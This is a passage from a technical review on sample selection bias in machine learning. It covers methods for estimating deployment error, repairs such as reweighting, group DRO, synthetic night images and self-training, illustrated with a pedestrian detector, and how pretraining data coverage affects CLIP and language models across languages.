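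Ulichney and Coston then used real outcomes from four laboratory tests, such as troponin, a marker of damage to the heart muscle. A patient's outcome was known only if a doctor had ordered the test. For BNP, a marker of strain on the heart, the combined method's error estimates for two of the hospitals were much higher than the source hospital's own figure. Because the untested patients' outcomes are unknown, this comparison can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

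It also makes the assumption about selection less plausible. The recorded inputs were demographics, details of the admission and the type of unit. A doctor may order a troponin test because a patient has chest pain, which those inputs may not record. Patients with chest pain are also more likely to have heart damage.

In further simulations, the researchers broke one assumption at a time. Every method became more biased as an unrecorded factor that affected both testing and outcomes grew stronger. The same happened when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed at the target. The combined method did relatively well in both cases, but a team cannot tell from its data how large such a violation is.

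Removing all labels from one extreme group in the source data did little harm to the combined method, probably because few target cases belonged to that group. Only the method that averages over source patients instead of target patients became biased, which supports this explanation. The result would not carry over to a group that is common in deployment.

### Estimating error from summary statistics

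A hospital may refuse to share patient records but publish averages, such as the percentage of smokers. In *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, El-Hay and Yanover (2022) weight the patients in one hospital's data so that their averages equal those published by another. Many sets of weights can usually do this, so they choose the set closest to equal weights. They then calculate the model's performance on the weighted patients.

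In simulations with 5,000 cases, models had an average AUC of about 0.84 on data like their training data and 0.73 on external data. The method's estimates of the external AUC were off by an average of 0.011 when the correlations between inputs were similar in both datasets. The average error grew to 0.043 when the correlations differed strongly, because the published averages did not include them. This larger error is still less than half of the drop in AUC between the two kinds of data.

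These statistics included the mean and variance of each input, calculated separately for people with and without the outcome. Studies often publish averages for these two groups. The method therefore needs no individual labels from the other hospital, but this version does require the hospital to have recorded outcomes. Because it uses those outcomes, it relies less on the assumption of covariate shift than a method that matches only the inputs.

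El-Hay and Yanover say that this method can't verify coverage, though it can detect some violations. If the detector's sample has no night frames, no set of weights can raise its night share to 30%, so the search for weights fails. But the search can succeed if the sample includes rain and night frames but none from rainy nights. The developers would then get an estimate that contains no information about rainy nights, which make up 6% of driving.

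### A worst-case bound from partly known selection

Developers may know only some of the factors that determined who entered the sample. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, calculate an upper limit on the deployment loss for this situation. Their method requires:

- the full distribution in the population of at least one factor that influenced selection, such as age or income
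- the population mean and variance of every other variable that might have influenced it
- a labelled sample that records all of these variables

Call the known selection factors u and the remaining ones v. The bound is

deployment loss ≤ E_train[ w(u) · φ · L ], where

w(u) = P_deploy(u) / P_train(u) and φ = max_v P_train(x, y | u, v) / P_train(x, y | u).

The importance weight w(u) corrects for the known factors. The ratio φ accounts for the unknown mix of the other factors by using the least favourable value of v for each kind of case.

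For the detector, the known factor could be whether it is day or night, and the other factor could be street lighting. Suppose 80% of the night frames in the sample show lit roads, where the detector misses 15% of pedestrians, and 20% show unlit roads, where it misses 40%. The overall miss rate at night is then 20%, as before. The developers know that 30% of driving happens at night but not how much of that is on unlit roads. In the worst case all of it is, so φ for a missed pedestrian at night is 40% / 20% = 2. If street lighting makes no difference by day, the upper bound on the overall miss rate is 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 40% = 13.4%.

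With more detailed inputs, the bound can exceed the loss in every actual group, because the formula takes the maximum separately for each combination of input and label, and the worst value of v may differ between combinations.

The population means and variances help identify v. The method fits a formula for each case's chance of selection so that weighting cases by the inverse of that chance reproduces those means and variances. It repeats this on 1,000 resamples of the data and keeps the variables whose influence on selection is clearly different from zero.

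Liu, Wang and Altman tested the bound on All of Us, an American research programme that combines questionnaires, measurements and medical records. They treated 255,612 participants as the population and simulated selection by factors such as income and insurance. They used 30 prediction tasks in which selection raised the log loss by at least 0.03. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

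In the main experiment, the bound was at or above the true loss, within a small tolerance, in 97% of cases. The best alternative, weighting by the known factors alone, did so in 82%. But the bound was too high by 0.06 on average, twice the smallest increase in loss studied, while the alternative was too low by only 0.01. Weighting by the known factors alone therefore gave a better single estimate, though the bound was a safer upper limit. The bound's weights were also very uneven, with a design effect of 26, which would reduce 10,000 cases to an effective sample size of about 380.

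A test with real selection used models trained on MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, and treated All of Us as the population. The bound came close to the true increase in loss for predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, and did much better than the alternatives. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two tasks, both chosen because the loss rose noticeably. The two databases also record diagnoses in different coding systems, so some of the increase may have come from differences in the labels rather than from selection. For a third task, predicting death within eight hours, All of Us had no matching outcome, so nobody could check the bound.

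The bound assumes that selection is unrelated to the inputs and the outcome after accounting for all the selection factors. It also assumes coverage. Liu, Wang and Altman say that nobody can prove either assumption with such limited data, but they offer approximate checks. To check coverage, one can compare the estimated chances of selection in the sample and the population, and calculate the design effect, which a cautious user might want well below 10. In simulations, the design effect averaged 50 or more with a population of 1,000 and less than 4 with the larger population.

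To check the assumption that selection depends only on the chosen factors, a developer can train a model to predict a variable among people with a similar chance of selection, then test it on people with a different chance. If it does much worse on the second group, selection probably depends on something else too. This check can't reveal an unrecorded selection factor whose effect is the same throughout the sample. To rule out such a factor, the developer has to learn how people came to be in the data.

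When the assumptions fail, the upper bound can be too low. This happened in small simulated samples that lacked some combinations of variables. It also happened with normally distributed continuous variables, because the method must estimate the density of cases in each region, and its estimates were sometimes far too high. The bound then underestimated the loss about as much as ordinary weighting did. Even with binary variables and the correct selection factors, about one in ten simulated bounds was too low, so a company should leave a margin above the bound when deciding whether to release a model.

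## Correcting the sample by collection, weighting and synthetic data

Once developers know roughly how much error a biased sample causes, they can add to the sample or change how the model learns from it. Which repair suits them depends mostly on how many labelled cases they have from the weak condition:

| Situation | Repair to try first | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The team can still record the condition | Collecting and labelling new cases | Time, equipment and annotators |
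| The sample has hundreds of cases from the condition, but too small a share | Weighting or resampling | The condition's share of deployment |
| The shares are unknown or may change, and no group may do badly | Training for the worst group | A group label for every training case |
| The team has many deployment cases but can't label them | Training on the model's own guesses | A model that already works fairly well in the condition |
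| The team can't record enough real cases in time | Synthetic cases | A realistic way of making them |

Collecting new night frames is the first choice because it adds information about what pedestrians look like in the dark, whereas weighting only changes how much the existing night frames count. Whichever repair the team chooses, the team needs some labelled real night frames to test the result. If no repair works well enough, the team can exclude night-time from the product's permitted use.

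### Choosing what to collect next

Suppose the pedestrian detector's developers can pay for 500 more labelled frames. For each condition, they can estimate how many misses the frames would prevent by multiplying the condition's share of all pedestrians by the expected fall in its miss rate, then divide by the cost of the frames. If a miss does more harm in some conditions than in others, they also multiply by a harm factor.

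To forecast the fall, they can retrain the detector on part of the data. Suppose it misses 26% of pedestrians at night when trained with 250 night frames and 20% with 500, so doubling the frames divides the miss rate by 1.3. If this pattern continues, 500 more will lower the rate to 15.4%. With the same pattern by day, where the detector already has 9,500 frames, 500 more will lower the rate only from 2% to 1.96%. With invented costs, the comparison looks like this:

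| 500 more frames from | Share of pedestrians | Miss rate before and after | Misses prevented per million pedestrians | Cost | Misses prevented per €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 2% → 1.96% | 270 | €4,000 | 67 |
| Night without snow | 29.9% | 20% → 15.4% | 13,800 | €6,000 | 2,300 |
| Snowy night | 0.1% | 60% → 30% (a guess) | 300 | €30,000 | 10 |

The example also shows why the first cases from a missing condition tend to help most. The drop in error often depends on the percentage by which the data grow, and 500 frames double the night data but add only 5% to the day data. The next 500 night frames would lower the miss rate by only 2.2 more points. Eventually the miss rate stops falling, because darkness makes some misses unavoidable.

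Even if a miss on a snowy night did a hundred times as much harm, ordinary nights would still rank higher. A team that follows only this ranking may never collect data in rare conditions. It can prevent this by also setting a maximum miss rate for every condition.

Accident statistics give a rough idea of harm. *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* (2024) quotes older estimates that nearly 49% of fatal collisions happen at night, although only 25% of travel does. A fatal collision is therefore almost three times as likely per unit of travel at night as by day. Part of this difference exists because people see poorly in the dark, so a team that used the whole ratio as a harm factor would count some of the difficulty of darkness twice.

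The same study tested which mix of lighting works best. The researchers trained detectors on five sets of about 32,000 images from BDD100K, the driving collection that Xu also used, and kept the number of objects of each class nearly equal. The small detector YOLOv5s had these mAP@0.5 scores:

| Training images | Day test | Night test | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All day | 72.4% | 43.6% | 62.4% |
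| 70% day, 30% night | 61.5% | 53.3% | 58.6% |
| Half day, half night | 65.9% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| 30% day, 70% night | 58.0% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| All night | 42.3% | 76.3% | 54.0% |

The even split did best on the mixed test, here and with three other types of detector. But the scores don't follow a smooth curve. Xu found that most of the improvement came from the first 5,000 night images, whereas here the first 9,850 raised the night score by 9.7 points and the next 6,566 raised it by 12.4. The even split also scored higher on day images than the set with 70% day images did. Most of the other detectors showed the same irregularities, so they probably came from the selection of images rather than the type of detector.

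The night score of 76.3% is doubtful. *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* reports 31,900 night images in the dataset and 31,890 in the night-only training set. That leaves only ten night images outside the training set, but the night test set had 5,000. Unless these counts are wrong, the researchers tested the detector mostly on images it was trained on. Their advice to train night-only detectors only on night images depends heavily on this score.

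They also added about 3,500 images from dusk and dawn to most of the sets. The night-only detector's day score rose from 42.3% to 49.9%, but the day-only detector's night score rose only from 43.6% to 45.1%. With the even split, both scores fell slightly. Twilight images are therefore a poor substitute for night images, although they may help a detector trained only on night images to work by day.

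### Why simple models benefit from weighting

The importance weights used to estimate deployment error can also be used in the training loss, so that each night frame counts 6 times and each day frame 0.74 times. Shimodaira's reason for doing this applies to models that are too simple to fit every condition and so must fit some better than others.

Suppose a detector has a single adjustable setting, c, which works best at 0 by day and at 1 at night. Let its loss be c² on a day frame and (1 − c)² on a night frame. Ordinary training on 95% day frames minimises

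0.95c² + 0.05(1 − c)²,

which gives c = 0.05. The setting is nearly perfect by day and nearly useless at night. With the weights, training minimises 0.70c² + 0.30(1 − c)², which gives c = 0.30. The average loss in deployment falls from 0.27 to 0.21, although the loss by day rises.

Now suppose the detector has separate settings for bright and dark images. Training with any nonzero weights will set one to 0 and the other to 1. Weighting then doesn't help, and with noisy data it makes the result less precise.

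With a moderate amount of data, the best weights lie between these extremes, and *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* selects them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss. Taking the square root of each weight is a simple compromise. A night frame then has a weight of 2.4 and a day frame 0.86, so night makes up 13% of the total weight. The effective sample size is about 8,800, versus 4,300 with the full weights.

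Liu and Ziebart warn in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014) that weighting produces large estimation errors when the bias is severe and labelled data are limited. They propose training a classifier against the worst-case relation between inputs and labels that is consistent with statistics from the sample.

Developers must also estimate the weights, which is hard for inputs with as many numbers as an image. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) trains a network to summarise each input in a shorter list of features, then estimates the weights from those features and fits a weighted model. Of four variants, this method had the highest average accuracy across six datasets.

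### Why weights can fade in large networks

A large network can often fit every training case, so it doesn't have to trade accuracy on day cases for accuracy on night cases. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting the cases affects such a network early in training but has less and less effect as training continues.

The usual classification loss helps to explain this. When the correct class leads the other by a large score difference m, the loss is about e^(−m). Giving the case a weight of 6 changes this to

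6e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 1.8)),

because the natural logarithm of 6 is about 1.8. The weighted case therefore has the same loss as an unweighted case whose lead is smaller by 1.8. That matters when the lead is 3 but hardly at all when it is 50. Once a network classifies all its training cases correctly, further training keeps enlarging the leads.

Byrd and Lipton drew on a theoretical result about linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate two categories perfectly, long training moves the boundary towards the position farthest from the nearest cases on both sides. Weighting the cases differently doesn't change that position, because it depends only on where the cases are.

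They tested whether this carries over to other networks by training one to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to how many test images the network labelled as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a given test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values. The first figure is somewhat inflated because each weighting's prediction was a majority vote of nine models. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model trained to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing.

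Two common techniques restored some of the weights' influence: L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. This is awkward for developers, because the effect of a weight of 6 then depends on a penalty unrelated to deployment.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained mathematically how the effect of weights fades during training and how weights affect performance on new cases. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still help when training stops after a limited number of steps. Whether they do depends on how they change the margin around the decision boundary and how well they balance the two populations.

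Weights may well help a detector that still makes errors on its training frames, because it is not in the extreme situation that Byrd and Lipton studied. Its developers should train it with and without weights, then compare the two versions on held-out real night frames.

The developers can also balance the data by deleting day frames or by drawing night frames more often. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) that drawing cases more often is equivalent on average to weighting them. Deleting day frames until the shares match deployment would leave 500 night frames and 1,167 day frames, and discard 8,333 usable images. Drawing night frames more often keeps every image, but gives the network more opportunities to memorise the same 500 night frames.

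### Training for the worst group

Importance weights require a reliable estimate of the deployment shares. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, avoids this by preparing for the least favourable mix of groups. Its objective is

min_f max_λ Σ_g λ_g L_g(f),

where f is the model, L_g is its average loss in group g, and the λ_g are possible shares that add up to 1. The least favourable mix puts the whole weight on the group with the highest loss, so training minimises the loss of the worst group. In practice, the program measures each group's loss as it goes and gives more weight to groups that are doing badly.

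For the detector with one setting, group DRO chooses c = 0.50, where day and night have the same loss:

| Training method | c | Loss by day | Loss at night | Average loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Importance weights | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Importance weights give the lowest average loss if 30% of driving really happens at night. If that share later rises to 80%, the average loss becomes 0.41 with importance weights but stays at 0.25 with group DRO. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) describes a medical use for this protection. It groups patients by their combination of test results, and each group's share of the data reflects doctors' habits in ordering tests, which may change.

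Group DRO can't protect a group that has no cases in the training sample, because that group's loss is unknown. It can also give too much weight to a group that is hard for every model. If darkness alone causes some of the misses at night, training may lower accuracy by day for small gains at night.

Another obstacle is that every training case needs a group label. A timestamp identifies the night cases, but there may be no record of whether the street was lit. *AIA²* (2026) describes two ways around this. In its original form, "Just Train Twice" trains an initial model, gives more weight to the training cases that model got wrong, and trains again. It still needs a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings. GEORGE looks for hidden groups by clustering the features of the cases within each class.

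### Group DRO compared with simple rebalancing

The simplest alternative to group DRO is to sample every group equally often. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on four image and text datasets. The two methods gave similar results, and the choice of groups mattered much more than the choice of method.

One of their tasks was to recognise fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that pacemakers and fluid went together in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. The two were unrelated in the test images. A model that had learned to rely on pacemakers did worse on the test, and its accuracy on the validation images differed between the sexes.

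A developer who noticed that difference might balance the data by sex. But the two sexes were already equally common in the training data, and balancing them left the link between pacemakers and disease intact. Grouping by both disease and pacemaker weakened the link. Averaged over the two methods, accuracy in the worse-served of the two groups defined by the second attribute (sex, in the X-ray task) was:

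- 70.5% with ordinary training
- 69.4% when the researchers balanced by that attribute
- 77.9% when they balanced by the label and the misleading cue
- 79.2% when they balanced by all three

Randomly chosen groups gave 69.3%. Alloula and colleagues therefore advise against correcting for a group just because the model does worse on it. If a pedestrian detector does badly in one city because the streets there are unlit, sampling all cities equally may help less than sampling more unlit streets. Alloula and colleagues tested only misleading correlations, so their experiments don't show what happens when a group is simply rare.

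Last-layer retraining takes less computation than retraining the whole network. Developers train a network in the ordinary way, keep the features it has learned, and retrain only the final layer on a smaller held-out set. In the best-known version, deep feature reweighting, this set contains the same number of cases from each group. The method can help only if the network has already learned useful features for the group it performs poorly on.

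Earlier researchers had reported gains from retraining on a held-out set even when it was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues first suspected that retraining itself tended to produce a fairer boundary, but their experiments did not support this. In four standard datasets, they then varied the smaller groups from 5% of the larger groups' size to equal size. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the original training data. So the benefit came mostly from the rebalancing, although perfect balance was not the best ratio on one language dataset.

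Comparisons of last-layer retraining with group DRO have given conflicting results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected models more strongly than deep feature reweighting but took longer to train. On one artificial dataset, group DRO raised accuracy on minority cases from near zero to about 50%, but lowered it in the majority groups. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), a method that chooses a weight for each case and retrains only the last layer beat group DRO while using fewer group labels. Its accuracy in the worst group was on average only 1 percentage point higher than that of deep feature reweighting.

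These methods can also fail when the composition of a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which bird species made up the minority group in an image dataset, and most of the methods tested became notably less accurate on the worst-performing group. A detector trained to do well on lit night streets could fail in the same way on unlit ones.

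Since no complicated method consistently performs best, a developer should try equal sampling first. Group DRO is worth the extra training time if it clearly improves results for the worst-performing group on held-out data.

### Translating day images into night images

Synthetic night images can save a team from labelling new ones. If a program darkens a daytime street photo without moving anything in it, the boxes that annotators drew around the pedestrians are still correct.

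Xu used CycleGAN, which learns from separate sets of day and night images, without needing matching pairs. A generator network turns day images into night images, and a discriminator network learns to distinguish these from real night images. The two are trained against each other, so each improves as the other does. A second generator and discriminator do the same for turning night images into day images. CycleGAN also requires that an image translated to night and back resemble the original, which discourages the generators from changing the layout of the street.

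Xu then trained YOLOv5s with and without the generated images and tested it on real night images:

| Real night images in the base set of 40,000 | mAP@0.5 without generated images | mAP@0.5 with generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 37.9% | 6.1 points |
| 5,000 | 41.9% | 44.3% | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | 43.4% | 45.5% | 2.1 points |
| 15,000 | 44.1% | 45.4% | 1.3 points |
| 20,000 | 45.5% | 45.7% | 0.2 points |

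Xu trained the translator on 4,386 real night images and 8,284 day images, so the first row does not show that a team can manage without collecting images at night. Training the translator required no bounding boxes, so the method did save annotation work.

Real night images may also have entered the detector's training set directly. Xu's augmented set includes "the set of real nighttime images in the training split". If "training split" means the base set in that row, that set had no real night images to include. If it means the training part of BDD100K as a whole, the detector also learned from labelled real night images, which could account for some or all of the 6.1 points. Xu doesn't state how many generated images went into each set, so the sets may also have differed in size.

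Even on the favourable reading, translation helped less than adding 5,000 labelled night images. A team that has already recorded 4,386 night images would probably gain more by labelling them than by using them only to train a translator. The 0.2-point gain in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance, since Xu used only one random seed.

Some teams do the reverse and brighten night images before passing them to a detector. *DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for training such methods. An automated car drove the same routes by day and at night on a closed test site. Eight days of driving produced more than 60,000 images, from which software selected 13,811 matching pairs. Four people then spent five hours each removing poor matches, which left 9,538 pairs.

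Wang and colleagues tested six brightening methods with a detector trained on general photographs. Without brightening, its average precision for cars at night was 31.6%. One method raised this to 36.3%, and the other five lowered it, in one case to 16.1%. An image that looks clearer to a person may therefore be harder for a detector to use.

The best method had a much larger effect on a detector that the researchers had trained further on daytime images from the test site, raising its night score from 16.6% to 55.0%. However, they had randomly split each recorded sequence between training and test sets, so the brightening network had learned from the same streets as in the test images and from very similar frames. On another company's public driving data, the same kind of network raised a camera-based detector's score for locating objects in 3D only from 13.4% to 14.8%.

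### Training on the model's own guesses

If a team has many unlabelled night images, it can let the detector label them. This is called self-training, and many versions use two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student:

1. The student learns from labelled day images, and the teacher starts as a copy of it.
2. The teacher draws boxes on unlabelled night images, and the program keeps those with high confidence.
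3. The student trains on these boxes as if they were correct.
4. The program moves the teacher's parameters slightly towards the student's, θ_teacher ← φ·θ_teacher + (1 − φ)·θ_student, and returns to step 2.

With φ close to 1, the teacher updates gradually, so a few bad examples don't change it abruptly. But if the teacher misses a dimly lit pedestrian, the student learns to treat that pedestrian as background, which makes the next teacher more likely to repeat the mistake, a problem researchers call confirmation bias.

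*Debiased Teacher for Day-to-Night Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, presented by Cui, Li and colleagues at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, describes a version designed to reduce this problem. It makes night-like images without a trained translator by lowering the brightness, adding the noise that cameras produce in low light, and pasting in glare from lamps. It also copies objects between these images and real night images, choosing rare classes such as motorcycles more often.

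Each class has its own confidence threshold, between 0.80 and 0.95, for selecting the teacher's boxes. A box below the threshold can still count if the student has found the same class of object in nearly the same place and the teacher's confidence is above 0.5. This recovers some objects that would be labelled as background under a strict threshold.

They used 36,728 labelled day images and 27,971 unlabelled night images from BDD100K, and tested on 3,929 other night images. All the detectors in this comparison were built on Faster R-CNN:

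| Training | mAP@0.5 at night | People | Cars | Motorcycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled day images only | 41.1% | 50.0% | 66.6% | 32.8% |
| Labelled night images only | 46.2% | 52.1% | 73.6% | 36.0% |
| Debiased Teacher | 50.9% | 52.8% | 63.2% | 45.7% |

The Debiased Teacher beat the night-trained detector on average even though it had no night labels. It also learned from the labelled day images and the generated ones, so the result does not show that labels are useless. A fairer comparison would train a detector on labelled images from both day and night, with the same additions. Results also varied widely by class. Compared with day-only training, the score rose by 2.8 points for people but fell by 3.4 for cars.

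The night-like images and the copying of objects accounted for most of the improvement. Ordinary self-training scored 45.8%. Adding simulated darkness, noise and glare raised the score to 48.9%, copying objects while favouring rare classes raised it to 50.3%, and the improved selection of boxes added the last 0.6 points. Copying objects without favouring rare classes lowered the score to 48.1%.

### How repairs can do harm

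Adding night images to a detector's training data can make it less accurate by day. In *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions*, detectors trained on half day and half night images scored between 0.7 and 6.5 points lower by day than detectors trained only on day images. The researchers kept the total number of images fixed, so each night image replaced a day image. A team that adds night images without removing day images can avoid some of this loss.

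Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the customer drives at night. Suppose correcting the sample lowers the pedestrian detector's miss rate at night from 20% to 12% but raises it by day from 2% to 3%. For customers who do 30% of their driving at night, the overall miss rate falls from 7.4% to 5.7%. For a delivery fleet that does 5% of its driving at night, it rises from 2.9% to about 3.5%.

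Further training on one condition can also worsen a model's performance on another. After Wang and colleagues trained their general-purpose detector further on daytime images from the test site, its score on night images fell from 31.6% to 16.6%.

Image translation can introduce artefacts. One of Xu's generated images has green noise across the sky, and a detector might learn to treat such noise as a sign of darkness. For a pedestrian detector, it would be worse if the translation blurred a distant person into the road. The box labelling that person would remain, so the detector would learn to find a pedestrian on empty asphalt. Developers can look for such errors by comparing a sample of translated images with the originals. They should also keep synthetic images out of the test set, where the detector could score well by recognising artefacts of the translation.

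Self-training can make a detector worse. On BDD100K at night, two of the adaptation methods that Cui and colleagues compared scored 39.4% and 39.8%, below the 41.1% of the detector with no adaptation. On a simulated driving dataset, UMT, an older teacher-student method, reduced the score for people from 40.4% to 7.7% while slightly improving the score for cars. Testing on a few hundred real night frames, labelled by annotators and kept out of training, would reveal such a collapse, but measuring the student's agreement with its teacher would not, because both can miss the same people.

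## Sample bias in large pretrained models

Many developers now start with a model that another organisation has trained on hundreds of millions of images or a large part of the public web, a stage called pretraining, and adapt it to their task. Pretraining can fill gaps in their own data that nobody knew about. If one web image in a million shows a snowy street at night, a random sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include none, while a sample of 400 million will include about 400.

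But the web is a selected sample too. People photograph some things far more often than others, and most web pages are in a few languages. The evidence up to 2026 suggests that broad pretraining leaves fewer conditions entirely missing from the training data. Models still do worse on conditions with little data, though, and outsiders often can't find out which ones those are.

### CLIP and the dispute over unfamiliar images

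In 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. It has one network for images and one for text, and training adjusts both so that each image's features resemble those of its own caption more than those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user compares its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match.

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a comparison between CLIP and an older network trained on ImageNet's web photographs. The two were equally accurate on ImageNet, but as the test images became less like ImageNet, the older network's accuracy fell while CLIP's stayed fairly high. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separately examined several differences between the networks that could explain this. It found that the choice of training data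 had by far the largest effect, and ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the training objective as main causes.

That result did not show what was special about the data. One of the test sets, ImageNet-Sketch, contains sketches of the same kinds of objects as ImageNet. Sketches look different from ImageNet's photographs but are common on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training images.

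They then retrained CLIP on about 200 million images, after removing 8.3 million that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score about 14%. Near-copies of the test images therefore explained little of CLIP's advantage.

Many other sketches remained in the training data, however. A year later, several of the same researchers removed the whole style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained classifiers to separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and graphics. At least 6.4% of the images in a collection pruned for the 2023 study turned out to be renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million images and tested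 it on several collections of each style, from which they had removed images of the wrong style:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training photographs as with 57 million. The 17.8% accuracy may be slightly too high, because the classifier that selected the photographs was set to be right 98% of the time, and some renditions may have slipped into the training data.

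The two studies are compatible because CLIP needed many images in the same style as the test images, but not near-copies of them. Sketches were missing from ImageNet but well covered in CLIP's training data, so much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new conditions came from better coverage. Photographs also helped somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

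### New combinations and new fields

A training set may contain sketches of cats and photographs of dogs but no sketches of dogs. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested such cases by controlling which styles and objects appeared together in training. CLIP needed a variety of styles in training to handle unseen styles or unseen combinations, but variety wasn't always enough. In some set-ups, CLIP did worse on unseen combinations than on an entirely unseen style.

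*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) found a similar gap in models that join an image network to a language model. A small connecting network, the adapter, learns from pairs of images and text. When the researchers left one concept, such as zebras, out of these pairs, the combined model failed to detect it, even though the image network and the language model could each recognise it separately. The researchers used an image network trained without any text. Models of this type often use CLIP's image network instead, which has already learned from captions, so the omission might do less harm there.

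Some of the best evidence that broad data reduce the problem comes from medicine. *nnFoundation* (2026) presents a model pretrained on a large and varied collection of 3D medical scans. Of all the models evaluated, it performed best overall under realistic clinical shifts. Pretrained models also did much better than models trained from scratch when few labelled scans were available. For a hospital with little data of its own, this benefit matters more than why pretraining works. But the collection may well include scans like those in the "shifted" tests, so the model's performance on them doesn't show that it would work on a kind of scan absent from the pretraining data.

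Forecasting provides evidence for the other answer, that pretraining changes where models do poorly. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested pretrained forecasting models on data from five fields, recorded after the models' release so that they couldn't have memorised it. The models still did better in fields like those in their pretraining data. In one field, a simple statistical method ranked first, and in another, nothing beat repeating the value from the previous season. The study also compared related models on identical series, so differences in how predictable the series were can't explain the advantage in familiar fields.

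Hekler and colleagues' image classifiers fit this pattern. Their calibration held up on altered web photographs but not on altered pictures of skin lesions.

### Languages with little text on the web

Coverage is convenient to test by language, because a program can count how much of the web is in each one. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested more than 50 language models by having them translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back. A panel of three AI models then judged how much of the original meaning remained, and the researchers checked the panel's judgments against those of professional annotators.

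| Language | Share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | about 0.74 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Across the languages, the score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of web text, so the amount of web text accounts for about three quarters of the variation. An increase in share from 0.001% to 0.01% goes with about the same gain in score as an increase from 0.1% to 1%. Maltese scores far higher than its share predicts, perhaps because the European Union publishes so many translated documents in it. Newer models have narrowed the gap between common and rare languages, but it was still large in August 2026.

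*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested 30 languages, mostly European, and likewise attributes the differences between languages within an open-weight model (one with downloadable parameters) largely to how much web text each language has. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested models on questions about the structure of languages, and all the models were more accurate for languages with a larger digital presence. The paper places 2,191 of the 2,485 languages it classifies in the lowest class, which has almost no digital text.

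An average over many languages can hide large differences between them. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), every model did better in English than on average in African languages. Yet Google's Gemini 2.0, by then an old model, identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation into African languages was harder.

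The choice of languages can also make a benchmark overestimate how well models perform. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled written standard, because they needed undisputed answers about grammar. This excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well models handle regional dialects.

Developers' choices about training data matter as well as the web's composition. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the language mix of undisclosed training data by having each model generate 100,000 texts from no prompt and identifying their languages. By the same count, 43.0% of Common Crawl was in English. They also gave models school mathematics problems translated into several languages:

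| Model series | Estimated English share of pretraining | Correct in English | Correct in Japanese | Correct in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 92.3% | 78.8% | 53.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 73.4% | 95.6% | 77.6% | 74.4% |
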